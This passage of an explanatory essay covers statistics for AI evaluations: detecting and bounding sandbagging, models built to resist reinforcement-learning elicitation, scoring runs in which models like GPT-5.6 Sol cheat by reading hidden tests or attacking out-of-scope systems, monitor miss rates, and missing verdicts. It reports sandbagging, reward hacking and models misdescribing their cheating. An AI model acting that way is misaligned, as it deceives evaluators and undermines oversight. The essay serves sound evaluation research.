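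A single score can be strong evidence when the threshold is lenient. The most dangerous action scores 90 in 75% of cases, and the safest does so in 1%. If a sandbagging agent would start with the most dangerous action, a first score of 90 is 75 times as likely from that agent as from one that starts with the safest action.

In simulations with a threshold of 500, the test separated the two hypotheses almost perfectly, even when the agent expected an unrealistically long period of freedom afterwards. With a threshold of 100 and only 100 steps of freedom, the test was almost useless. An agent with little room for dangerous scores and a lot to gain from release takes the safest action nearly all the time, just like an incompetent agent. If the two strategies were identical, the ratio would be 1 for every sequence of scores. The threshold of 100 is a little artificial, though, because the safest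 action would average 120 points over 50 tests and so often reach the threshold anyway.

The test assumes that the evaluator knows how likely each action is to produce each score, what threshold the agent believes applies and how much freedom it expects. It also assumes that the agent follows the calculated strategy exactly and that real incompetence looks like the one form of incompetence in the model. Dyer and colleagues point out that an advanced agent might foresee the test and sandbag in a way that avoids it. They suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the evaluation is or how long it could act freely afterwards. That would make sandbagging easier to detect in their model, but nobody has shown that the test works on a real language model.

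An evaluator can also change the apparent stakes while keeping the tasks the same. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answers harmless questions with or without a note saying they are part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The questions are equally hard either way, so consistently lower scores with the note would suggest that the model is holding back. Unchanged scores would be weaker evidence of honesty, because the model might not have believed the note.

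### Removing sandbagging without proving it

A method for detecting sandbagging has to catch sandbagging models without accusing benign ones, while a method for removing it only has to ensure that no model ends up underperforming. Baobab's 10-point gain was a false alarm for the blue team, but it would have been useful to an evaluator who only wanted to know what Baobab could do.

An evaluator can often score capability without deciding whether failures were deliberate. The evaluator elicits the best performance possible, counts the successes and treats the remaining failures as unresolved. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on demonstrations of the kind of task being tested. They still want better detection, partly because sandbagging is itself a warning sign.

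However, the gain from training is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while the demonstration raised it by about 35. Training can also teach a model skills it lacked, as it clearly did in noughts and crosses. An evaluator has to decide whether the score should describe the model as it was or what someone could get from it with a little training. The second seems more relevant if outsiders will be able to train the model.

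Good demonstrations may also not exist, for example in open-ended research. An alternative is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores well among the model's own attempts, so it depends on the model sometimes making good ones. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that avoid making good attempts. One normally passed about 65% of the checks on a set of programming tasks, but only about 20% when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning recovered little of the difference in the most strongly trained version, while training on correct examples recovered all of it within about 100 steps.

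These models were fairly easy to catch because another language model could identify them from their answers alone. Jang and colleagues also found that frontier models could reason explicitly about holding back during training if they knew enough about it, but were less inclined to act on such a plan.

### How much ability could still be hidden

Elicitation can give an upper limit on ability if the evaluator is willing to assume something about how well it works. Return to the model that solved 30 of 100 tasks, and suppose that it solves the same 30 and 15 more after elicitation. Let *W* be the number of tasks that it could have solved at first but didn't. If elicitation recovers at least a share *e* of these withheld successes, then

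*e* × *W* ≤ 15, so *W* ≤ 15/*e*,

and the model's ability is at most 30 + 15/*e*.

| Assumed share recovered (*e*) | Most successes withheld | Highest possible ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 70, since only 70 tasks are left | 100 |

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 55 of these tasks. An evaluator who assumes that *e* is at least 0.75 would conclude that the model falls below this threshold, while one who assumes only that *e* is at least 0.5 could not rule out that the model meets it. Both evaluators have the same results, which don't show which assumption is right.

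The upper limit still holds if elicitation taught the model to solve some of the 15 newly solved tasks, because the model had then withheld fewer than 15 successes. But in that case the original model may not have been able to solve as many as 45 tasks. The limit must also be calculated from the number of newly solved tasks, which can be larger than the rise in the score. If the model gained 20 tasks and lost 5 of its original 30, the score would still be 45, but the limit would be 30 + 20/*e*.

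The method fails if elicitation does nothing. With *e* = 0 there is no upper limit, since any number of withheld successes would fit the results. An evaluator who wrongly assumes a positive *e* would conclude that a model that resisted elicitation perfectly has no hidden ability. For example, if the model solves 30 tasks before elicitation and the same 30 after, the formula gives 30 + 0/*e*, which is 30 for every positive *e*.

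An evaluator can try to measure *e* on a password-locked copy of the model, whose full ability is known. The value depends on the elicitation method as well as the model. In Jang and colleagues' programming experiment, it was close to 0 for reinforcement learning and close to 1 for training on correct examples. Taylor and colleagues warn that ability may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that sandbags on its own. The measured *e* could then be too high, making the upper limit on ability too low.

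## Deciding what the score should measure when a model breaks the rules

A success can also be hard to score when the model gets the required result by breaking the rules of the task, for example by finding a stored copy of the answer. Even an evaluator who knows exactly what happened may not know how to mark the run, because the right mark depends on what the score is for.

Statisticians call the exact quantity a score should estimate the *estimand*. In the deception example, each rule for scoring the salesman transcripts defined a different deception rate, and therefore a different estimand.

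### How drug trials handle the problem

People who run drug trials face a similar choice when a patient stops taking the drug or starts taking a second one. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for medicines regulators and drug companies, endorsed a guideline on such cases, ICH E9(R1). The FDA's edition, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that the trial's question is about. Trialists should choose the estimand before the trial starts, so that they can't look at the results and then pick whichever question gives the answer they want.

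In the guideline, an *intercurrent event* is an event after treatment begins that affects how to interpret a measurement, or whether there is anything to measure. Examples are stopping a drug, switching drugs and dying during the trial. Intercurrent events differ from missing data, such as the measurement nobody takes because a patient has left the trial. If a patient switches drugs, doctors can still measure the patient's health at the end, but the trialists have to decide whether that measurement answers their question.

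A run in which a model cheats is usually more like the patient who switched drugs, because the transcript is complete and the evaluator can see the result. A verdict is missing only if the evaluator wants to know what the model would have done without cheating.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Each has a rough equivalent in model evaluation.

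| Strategy | In a drug trial | In a model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Composite variable | Stopping the drug because of side effects counts as treatment failure | Breaking the rules counts as failing the task |
| Treatment policy | The patient's final health counts, whatever other medicine they took | The result counts, whatever route the model took |
| Hypothetical | Trialists estimate how patients would have done if no other medicine had been available | The evaluator estimates how the model would have done without the loophole |
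| While on treatment | Only symptoms before the patient stops the drug count | Only progress before the model breaks a rule counts |
| Principal stratum | Only patients who would be able to tolerate the drug count | Only tasks on which the model would not break the rules count |

The last two are hard to apply to models. Scoring progress up to the first violation requires tasks with intermediate milestones, and many tasks only have a final pass or fail. The principal stratum strategy requires the evaluator to know which tasks a model *would* cheat on, and a handful of runs may not show this.

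The composite strategy suits a customer who wants to know how often a model will do a job properly. But it gives the same zero to a model that cannot do the task and to one that could have done it honestly but took a shortcut. The score therefore combines a model's ability with its tendency to follow the rules, and in a dangerous-capability evaluation it may make a model look weaker than it is.

Accepting any route has a different weakness. A patient who recovers with the help of a second drug has recovered, but a model that breaks the rules may not have achieved anything. If it finds the flag in a hacking test by attacking a computer outside the task's scope, it has still hacked something, and a criminal wouldn't care about the scope. But if it copies the expected answer from the test's own files, it hasn't written a working program, and in ordinary work those files wouldn't exist. Counting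 the copied answer as a success mostly measures skill at beating that particular test.

The European Medicines Agency notes that trialists can often estimate a treatment-policy effect reliably when other estimands need assumptions that nobody can agree on. It suggests reporting the share of patients who took additional medicine alongside the effect. An evaluator could likewise publish the share of runs that succeeded by any route alongside the share that broke the rules.

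An evaluator who uses a hypothetical estimand has to specify the hypothetical scenario. The agency's example, "if the patient does not take additional medication", could mean that the medicine was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. "If the model had not cheated" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the evaluator had closed the loophole, written clearer rules or tested a version trained to obey them, and the score could be different in each case. The scenario should also be relevant in practice. A developer can close the loopholes in a test, but a company that uses the model probably can't remove every shortcut from its own systems.

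### Why discarding the cheating doesn't measure honest ability

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated can misrepresent what it can do honestly. For example, the model discussed earlier, which legitimately solved 30 of 100 tasks, might have produced the required result by cheating in 20 of the other 70.

| Treatment of the 20 runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30 / 100 | 30% |
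| Count them as successes | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Discard them | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |

Without the loophole, the model might have solved any number of those 20 tasks, so its score would have been between 30% and 50%. Discarding them gives the right score only if the model would have solved 37.5% of them, the same share as of the other 80. That would be roughly true if the model cheated at random. But if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, it might have solved only 2 of the 20, for a score of 32%. If it cheats to save effort on tasks it finds easy, it might have solved 16, for a score of 46%. Discarding items can bias a score in this way whenever they differ from the rest.

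There is some evidence that models cheat when they are stuck. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. According to URIBurner's summary of the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that need eight hours or more involved cheating.

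Discarding the attempts where a model cheated also spoils comparisons between models. If one model cheats on the longest tasks and another on the shortest, the two end up being scored on different sets of tasks. The European Medicines Agency makes the same point about patients who stop taking a drug. Those who stop taking one drug often differ from those who stop taking another, so comparing the two groups confuses the effects of the drugs with differences between the people.

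### The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into all of this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The task lengths it estimated are called *50% time horizons*, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, so it measures difficulty, not how long a model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

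METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time in hours, the probability of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)).

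The number *a* measures how well the model does on one-hour tasks, and *b* measures how much its odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The curve reaches 50% where *a* − *b* log₂ *t* = 0, so the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) hours.

The shape of the curve is an assumption. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

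For Sol, the main problem was cheating, which METR defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed to get a better result. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

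| Treatment of cheating attempts | What the number describes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | Completing tasks within the rules | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | Performance in whatever runs remain | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Getting the result by any route | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval in the middle row is very wide because METR lost data on long tasks. If a model cheats in all six attempts at a task, discarding them leaves no data on that task, and this happened with several informative long tasks. METR most needed the long tasks because the success rate of a model that completes nearly all the short ones falls to 50% somewhere among the long ones, or beyond them.

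The estimate quickly becomes unstable when the remaining runs leave *b* uncertain. Suppose they establish that a model succeeds 90% of the time on eight-hour tasks. The odds of success at eight hours are then 9 to 1, so the time horizon is 8 × 2^(ln 9 / *b*) hours.

| Value of *b* | Success on four-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 37 hours |
| 0.5 | 94% | 168 hours |
| 0.3 | 92% | 1,280 hours |

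Telling 96% from 92% would take many runs on four-hour tasks, and the time horizon changes by a factor of about 35. The upper end of METR's interval for Sol, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The estimate of over 270 hours was far above 16 hours, the most that METR thought its tasks could measure reliably. The estimate of 11.3 hours was below that limit, and it may reasonably describe what Sol does within the rules under METR's instructions. But METR wanted to know what Sol *could* do, and Sol may have been able to complete the task honestly in some of the runs that METR marked as failures.

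Treating 71 hours as a compromise between the other two figures would also be a mistake. In ICH E9(R1), a sensitivity analysis changes the assumptions while keeping the estimand fixed, and METR's three calculations don't keep it fixed. If METR found all the cheating, 11.3 hours and 270 hours are roughly the lowest and highest answers to the hypothetical question of how Sol would have done with the loopholes closed, but the results give no reason to think the answer is near 71 hours.

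Whether cheating counts as success also affects how much progress there seems to have been. Gala Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, at 5.7 hours under its standard rules and 13 hours when cheating counted as success. Sol's time horizon is about twice GPT-5.4's if cheating counts as failure and more than 20 times as long if it counts as success.

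### What METR relied on instead

METR still assessed Sol's risk, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research and development, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

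The trend in time horizons counted against the highest estimate of 270 hours, which is about four and a half doublings above the standard estimate of 11.3 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, four and a half doublings would take more than two and a half years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, and even then they would take about a year and a half. The standard estimate was unremarkable, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

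This reasoning seems sensible, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement. One purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend, which can't be inferred from the trend itself. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and cheating might have affected them too. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions.

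### How often models break the rules

METR's estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours both depend on detecting cheating. If reviewers miss it, both calculations count the run as an honest success. The estimate of over 270 hours doesn't depend on detection, because it counts any run that cheats successfully as a success.

In a study of cheating that AISI published in July 2026, every model tried to cheat in some of its runs on AISI's hacking tests, although AISI had not prompted any of them to. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs. The attempts included looking for solutions online, attacking systems that were not the target and probing the evaluation software. To detect them, AISI used a language model that read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning, and labelled individual actions as well as whole runs.

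These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no cheating in those results has gone undetected. AISI can't rule out cheating that its reviewers would not recognise.

AISI describes the rates as lower limits because the monitor may miss some attempts. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had already found. Those examples may include few cases that are hard for people to spot, so the monitor could miss more in practice than AISI estimated.

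False alarms push the rate the other way. If the monitor catches a share *s* of the runs with cheating and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose the monitor catches 80% of cheating. With no false alarms, a flagged rate of 14.1% implies a true cheating rate of 17.6%. If the monitor also flags 5% of honest runs, the true rate is 12.1%. So AISI's figures are lower limits only if there are fewer false alarms than missed cases, which its revisions were meant to ensure.

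Asking the models about their conduct could not reliably replace the monitor. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Misunderstandings are especially a problem for the composite strategy. An evaluator who fails a model for breaking an unclear rule is partly measuring how clear the instructions were. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can influence how often models cheat.

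AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and it suspects that the details of training matter more. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a new model's cheating from its general ability. A rate from difficult tests also may not carry over to everyday use. Transformer reports that OpenAI simulated Sol's behaviour on real coding tasks from its own employees, and found that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of them. This measure differs from METR's and AISI's. But if models cheat less in ordinary work than on hard tests, counting cheating as failure could make a model look less useful than it is.

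### Changes at METR since June 2026

METR has since relied on other kinds of evidence and extended its set of tasks. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

METR published new capability results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original tasks, along with more open-ended ones. Its account mentions no new rule for scoring cheating. Under the method METR describes on its time-horizon page, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to change the scores.

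Adding more long tasks should make the time horizon less fragile, because if a few were lost to cheating, others would remain to fit the curve. Evaluators would still have to decide whether a run that breaks the rules should count as a failure. Some of the open-ended tasks avoid part of the problem because METR's researchers mark the results themselves. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. A model can't pass that task by finding the answers to an automatic test, though it might still mislead the people marking it.

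## Leaving unresolved items out

Leaving unresolved items out is the easiest way to handle them, and software often does it by default. In the deception test, this means dividing the 10 deceptive transcripts by the 160 resolved ones, which gives 6.25%. METR's discarded runs showed how much leaving items out can change such a figure when those items differ from the rest. How much it changes the figure in the deception test depends on why the other 40 transcripts have no verdict. For now, we assume that all 40 have a true answer that we don't know, so that there is a true rate to compare with.

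### Three ways for a verdict to go missing

Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, observed that most articles on missing values assumed the values were "missing at random" and ignored why they were missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when a statistician may ignore the cause. Statisticians now sort causes into three categories, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* traces to the 1976 paper.

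Let Yᵢ be 1 if the model deceived the user in transcript *i*, as before, and let Mᵢ be 1 if the transcript has no verdict. Let Xᵢ stand for everything the evaluator can observe about the transcript, such as its length and topic.

| Mechanism | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The probability that Mᵢ = 1 is the same for every transcript | A network fault drops one call to the judge in five, whatever the transcript contains |
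| Missing at random | The probability depends on Xᵢ but not otherwise on Yᵢ | The judge often fails on long transcripts, but among transcripts of the same length it loses deceptive and honest ones equally often |
| Missing not at random | The probability depends on Yᵢ even among transcripts with the same Xᵢ | A model that deceives also hides what it knew, so its deceptive transcripts are harder to resolve than honest ones that look the same |

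The names are easy to misread, since "missing at random" allows a strong pattern as long as the evaluator can observe what drives it. Even statisticians have used the term inconsistently, according to Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*

An evaluator can sometimes show that verdicts are not missing completely at random, for instance by finding that the unresolved transcripts are much longer than the others. But the evaluator cannot show from the results alone that verdicts are missing at random. Suppose the evaluator finds 10 deceptive transcripts and 150 honest ones, and leaves 40 unresolved. If 2 of the 40 are deceptive, the evaluator resolved 10 of 12 deceptive transcripts (83%) and 150 of 188 honest ones (80%), so deception made almost no difference to whether a transcript was resolved. If 10 of the 40 are deceptive, the evaluator resolved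 10 of 20 deceptive transcripts (50%) and 150 of 180 honest ones (83%), so a deceptive transcript was three times as likely to go unresolved. The observed results are the same in both cases. Recording more about each transcript doesn't help, because the same ambiguity remains among transcripts that share every recorded feature.

To choose between the two cases, the evaluator needs either later verdicts on some of the 40 or some knowledge of why the verdicts are missing. For questions about intent, the evaluator usually has a little of that knowledge. These transcripts are unresolved because they don't show what the model knew, and a competent deceiver would tend to produce transcripts like that. It therefore seems more sensible to start by assuming that the verdicts are missing not at random.

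### How large the error can be

Let *r* be the share of items that the evaluator resolved, *p*₁ the deception rate among them, and *p*₀ the rate among the unresolved items. The true rate is

*r* × *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *p*₀.

Exclusion reports *p*₁. Subtracting the true rate from it gives the error:

*p*₁ − *r* × *p*₁ − (1 − *r*) × *p*₀ = (1 − *r*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

In the deception test, *r* is 0.8 and *p*₁ is 6.25%. If 10 of the 40 unresolved transcripts are deceptive, *p*₀ is 25% and the true rate is 10%. The error from exclusion is 0.2 × (6.25 − 25) = −3.75 percentage points. The model needed a rate below 10% to pass, so it should fail, but exclusion passes it with a rate of 6.25%.

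Excluding the unresolved transcripts can understate the deception rate by much more than it can overstate it. Exclusion overstates the rate by 1.25 percentage points if all 40 are honest, and understates it by 18.75 points if all 40 are deceptive. This asymmetry arises whenever the bad behaviour is rare among the resolved items, because its rate among the unresolved ones can then be only slightly lower but much higher.

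A larger test doesn't shrink this error. With 160 resolved transcripts, a standard 95% interval around 6.25% runs from about 2.5% to 10%, so it barely includes the true rate. With ten times as many transcripts and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 5.1% and 7.4% and no longer includes the true rate.

A smaller share of unresolved items does shrink the error, since 1 − *r* multiplies everything else. Khan and Carriquiry (2022) report in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that some researchers ignore missing data below 5% or 10%, but they warn that data missing not at random can distort an estimate even when little is missing. Such distortion matters most for rare behaviour. If a model sabotages 1 of 990 resolved runs and another 10 runs are unresolved, exclusion gives a rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be 11 in 1,000, about eleven times as high.

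### When reweighting helps

If verdicts are missing at random, the evaluator can correct the bias from leaving out unresolved items by comparing similar items with each other. Suppose half of the 200 transcripts are short, half are long, and all the unresolved ones are long.

| Length | Transcripts | Resolved | Deceptive among the resolved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
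| Long | 100 | 60 | 9 | 15% |

Plain exclusion gives long transcripts too little weight, because they make up half the test but only 60 of the 160 verdicts. Stratifying means calculating the rate in each group and then averaging the groups by their share of the whole test:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 15% = 8%.

Reweighting gives the same answer by counting each resolved long transcript as 100/60, or about 1.67, transcripts. Either method is right on average if the resolved long transcripts are typical of all the long ones.

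If 10 of the 40 unresolved long transcripts are deceptive, the 40 aren't typical of long transcripts. Of the 19 deceptive long transcripts, 10 (53%) are unresolved, compared with 30 of the 81 honest ones (37%). The adjustment moves the estimate from 6.25% to 8%, less than halfway to the true 10%, and the model still passes.

A bad choice of groups can make the estimate worse. Suppose the evaluator instead groups the transcripts by whether the model gave the user a false figure. All 40 unresolved transcripts contain one. If the 10 deceptive transcripts do too and the 150 honest ones don't, then every resolved transcript with a false figure is deceptive. Stratifying would apply that 100% rate to all 50 transcripts with a false figure, giving an overall estimate of 25%. Because the evaluator could recognise only the blatant lies, this estimate assumes that the model never made an honest mistake.

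The same 160 verdicts can therefore produce 6.25%, 8% or 25%, and choosing between these figures requires an argument about why verdicts went missing. If a group has no resolved items, there is no rate to apply to it, so neither method can be used without borrowing one from somewhere else.

### How Inspect makes the choice

Evaluators often exclude items without deciding to. In AISI's example, a crash and an unreadable grade leave two of four answers without verdicts, and Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5. In the formula, *r* and *p*₁ are both 0.5, and *p*₀ is unknown. The true accuracy is 0.25 if both unresolved answers were wrong and 0.75 if both were right.

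AISI counts the tested model's formatting failures but drops answers when the judge makes a formatting error. This is fair to the model, which shouldn't lose marks because the judge malfunctioned, but the dropped answers may differ from the rest. The judge may well fail more often on long, muddled answers, which are also more likely to be wrong, and dropping them would then make the reported accuracy too high.

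By default, Inspect stops the run at the first error, so a crashed answer is dropped from the denominator only if the evaluator has set it to continue after errors. If a scorer returns nothing, the answer doesn't appear even in the count of unscored samples.

Averaging over repeated runs can hide missing grades completely. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks twice each, succeeding once and failing once on every task. The judge grades all ten successes but returns no grade for the ten failures. The true success rate is 50%, but Inspect's default averaging, which skips ungraded runs, would report 100% accuracy and no unscored samples, even though only 10 of the 20 runs were graded. Averaging can also discard the recorded reasons for missing grades if those reasons differ between runs.

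### Judges that refuse to answer

A judge can also decline to give a verdict. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 judges gave the same verdict when the instructions were reworded. One task was to choose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19. Given the same prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined.

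In the main comparison on this task, Sonnet returned a verdict in 583 of 1,000 calls, refused in 249, and gave a reply the scoring program couldn't read in 168. Counting refusals as unreadable replies would put Sonnet's rate of format failures at 41.7%. Leaving the refusals out gives 168 of 751, or 22.4%. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave refusals out because the judge never reached a verdict, but they count an unreadable reply as a disagreement between the two wordings because the judge did complete an answer.

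Removing unresolved pairs is a concern because the experiment changes the wording to see how it affects the verdict. If a judge answers under one wording and refuses under the other, the wording has made a difference, and dropping the pair discards that effect. Statisticians call this selecting on a post-treatment variable. Dropping runs in which a model suspects a test can raise the same problem if whatever the evaluator varied also affects suspicion.

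Bellibatlu and colleagues first recalculated the scores on the 187 of 250 items that every judge had answered under both wordings, and the estimates moved by less than 0.01. This supports exclusion, since it suggests that the differences between the judges didn't come from scoring them on different items. But no judge refused any of these 187 items, so they can't show what Sonnet would have done with the others. The researchers then allowed for any outcome on the 130 of Sonnet's 500 pairs that had no usable comparison, and found that its agreement with itself could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746.

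Refusals by the judge are a concern in dangerous-capability evaluations because a judge that refuses to grade answers about pathogens, for example, would leave the most important items unscored.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found in *GYROval* that leaving items out made little difference to their results. They gave 20 models short scenarios with two acceptable courses of action, to see which cultural values each model favoured, and ranked the models by their choices. They left out refusals and unreadable replies, which made up 1.79% of the English responses, then repeated the analysis with each gap filled by the most common answer to that item. Their main statistic, Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.0051. Their conclusions also held across 48 versions of the analysis, which varied other choices as well, such as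 whether to drop scenarios with fewer than five valid runs.

More evaluators should run this check, but it seems to have missed the most difficult gaps. In 38 cases, all from four of the models, a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs, which left 1,140 missing responses with no common answer to copy. Didenko and colleagues report filling 1,518 of 2,658 gaps, which leaves exactly 1,140. So the check mostly covered scenarios that the model had usually answered, where guessing the missing answer is easy. Rankings are also less sensitive to errors than pass marks, because an error can push a model over a threshold without changing the order of the models.

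### Inconclusive findings by firearms examiners

Forensic scientists have argued about a similar problem for years, with higher stakes and better data. A firearms examiner compares the marks on two bullets and reports an identification (they came from the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive finding. American judges may consider a technique's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony, so researchers measure it in "black-box" studies, where the right answers are known to the researchers but not to the examiners.

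Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) reported such a study by the FBI, with 173 volunteer examiners, in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. These are the results for bullets, excluding the few comparisons that examiners found unsuitable or recorded improperly.

| Bullets | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
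| From different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

The false-positive rate is the share of bullets from different guns that examiners wrongly called a match. It depends almost entirely on how the 1,861 inconclusive findings are scored.

| Treatment of the inconclusive findings | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the denominator but don't count them as errors | 20 / 2,842 | 0.70% |
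| Leave them out | 20 / 981 | 2.04% |
| Count them as errors | 1,881 / 2,842 | 66.2% |

Monson and colleagues used the first treatment. Their headline estimate of 0.656% also accounts for some examiners making more errors than others. Exclusion almost triples the rate here, so it doesn't always make results look better. The published method is a form of imputation because it counts every inconclusive finding the same as a correct elimination when calculating this rate.

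Defenders of the published method argue that a bullet doesn't always carry enough marks to support a conclusion, and that an examiner who can't tell should say so. Monson and colleagues add that inconclusive findings protect against bad identifications, and that counting them as errors would mix a serious mistake with an honest admission of doubt. *Blind testing in firearms* compares an inconclusive finding to the detection limit in toxicology, below which an instrument can't measure a substance reliably. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, defend a similar practice in a study of handwriting examiners. They don't count inconclusive findings as correct either when they calculate how often examiners are right, and they report several versions of the rates.

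Critics reply that examiners can lower their measured error rate by calling more comparisons inconclusive. An examiner who did this for every difficult bullet could have a nearly perfect record. *How to make better forensic decisions* points out that the option removes the comparisons examiners would be least likely to get right. According to *A call for open science in forensics*, which discusses the FBI study under the name Ames II, well over 40% of the examiners' comparisons were inconclusive, and each examiner's threshold for choosing that answer directly affects the measured accuracy.

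Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The defence is convincing about what an examiner should report in a single case, but it gives much weaker support for using 0.70% as a guide to how examiners would do on difficult bullets if they had to decide. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, object to treating all inconclusive findings alike, whether as correct or as irrelevant, and instead look at how the findings vary between items and between examiners.

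Because the researchers knew the right answers, the FBI counts show how far leaving out unresolved items can distort an estimate, which an evaluator with 40 unresolved transcripts can't measure. Examiners were inconclusive on 65% of bullets from different guns and only 20% of bullets from the same gun, so the chance of a definite verdict depended heavily on the truth. Using only the definite verdicts, someone would estimate that 52% of the bullet sets came from the same gun (1,096 identifications among 2,098 verdicts). The real share was 33% (1,405 of 4,247). Correcting all 61 mistaken verdicts would make the estimate 53%, so nearly all of the gap comes from leaving out the inconclusive findings.

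It also follows that an inconclusive finding is evidence. In this study it was about three times as likely for bullets from different guns as for bullets from the same gun, so it reduces the odds of a match to roughly a third. That ratio could be different in real cases, partly because the study used deliberately difficult specimens and 7% of the examiners followed laboratory policies against eliminating a bullet on its individual marks, but discarding the finding would still lose information. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* recounts an argument by Swofford and colleagues that researchers should publish the whole table of findings instead of reducing it to error rates. For a model evaluation, that would mean publishing the counts of unresolved items and of each kind of verdict, so that readers can recalculate the score under another rule.

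### Comparisons that nobody returned

Firearms studies have a second gap that gets less attention, which is that examiners often fail to return some of the comparisons they agreed to do. Khan and Carriquiry estimated that examiners in the FBI study left about 35% of the assigned bullet comparisons undone across all stages. For the stage described above, they estimated that at least 17.9% of the comparisons relevant to the false-positive rate were left undone. The published error rates exclude these missing comparisons.

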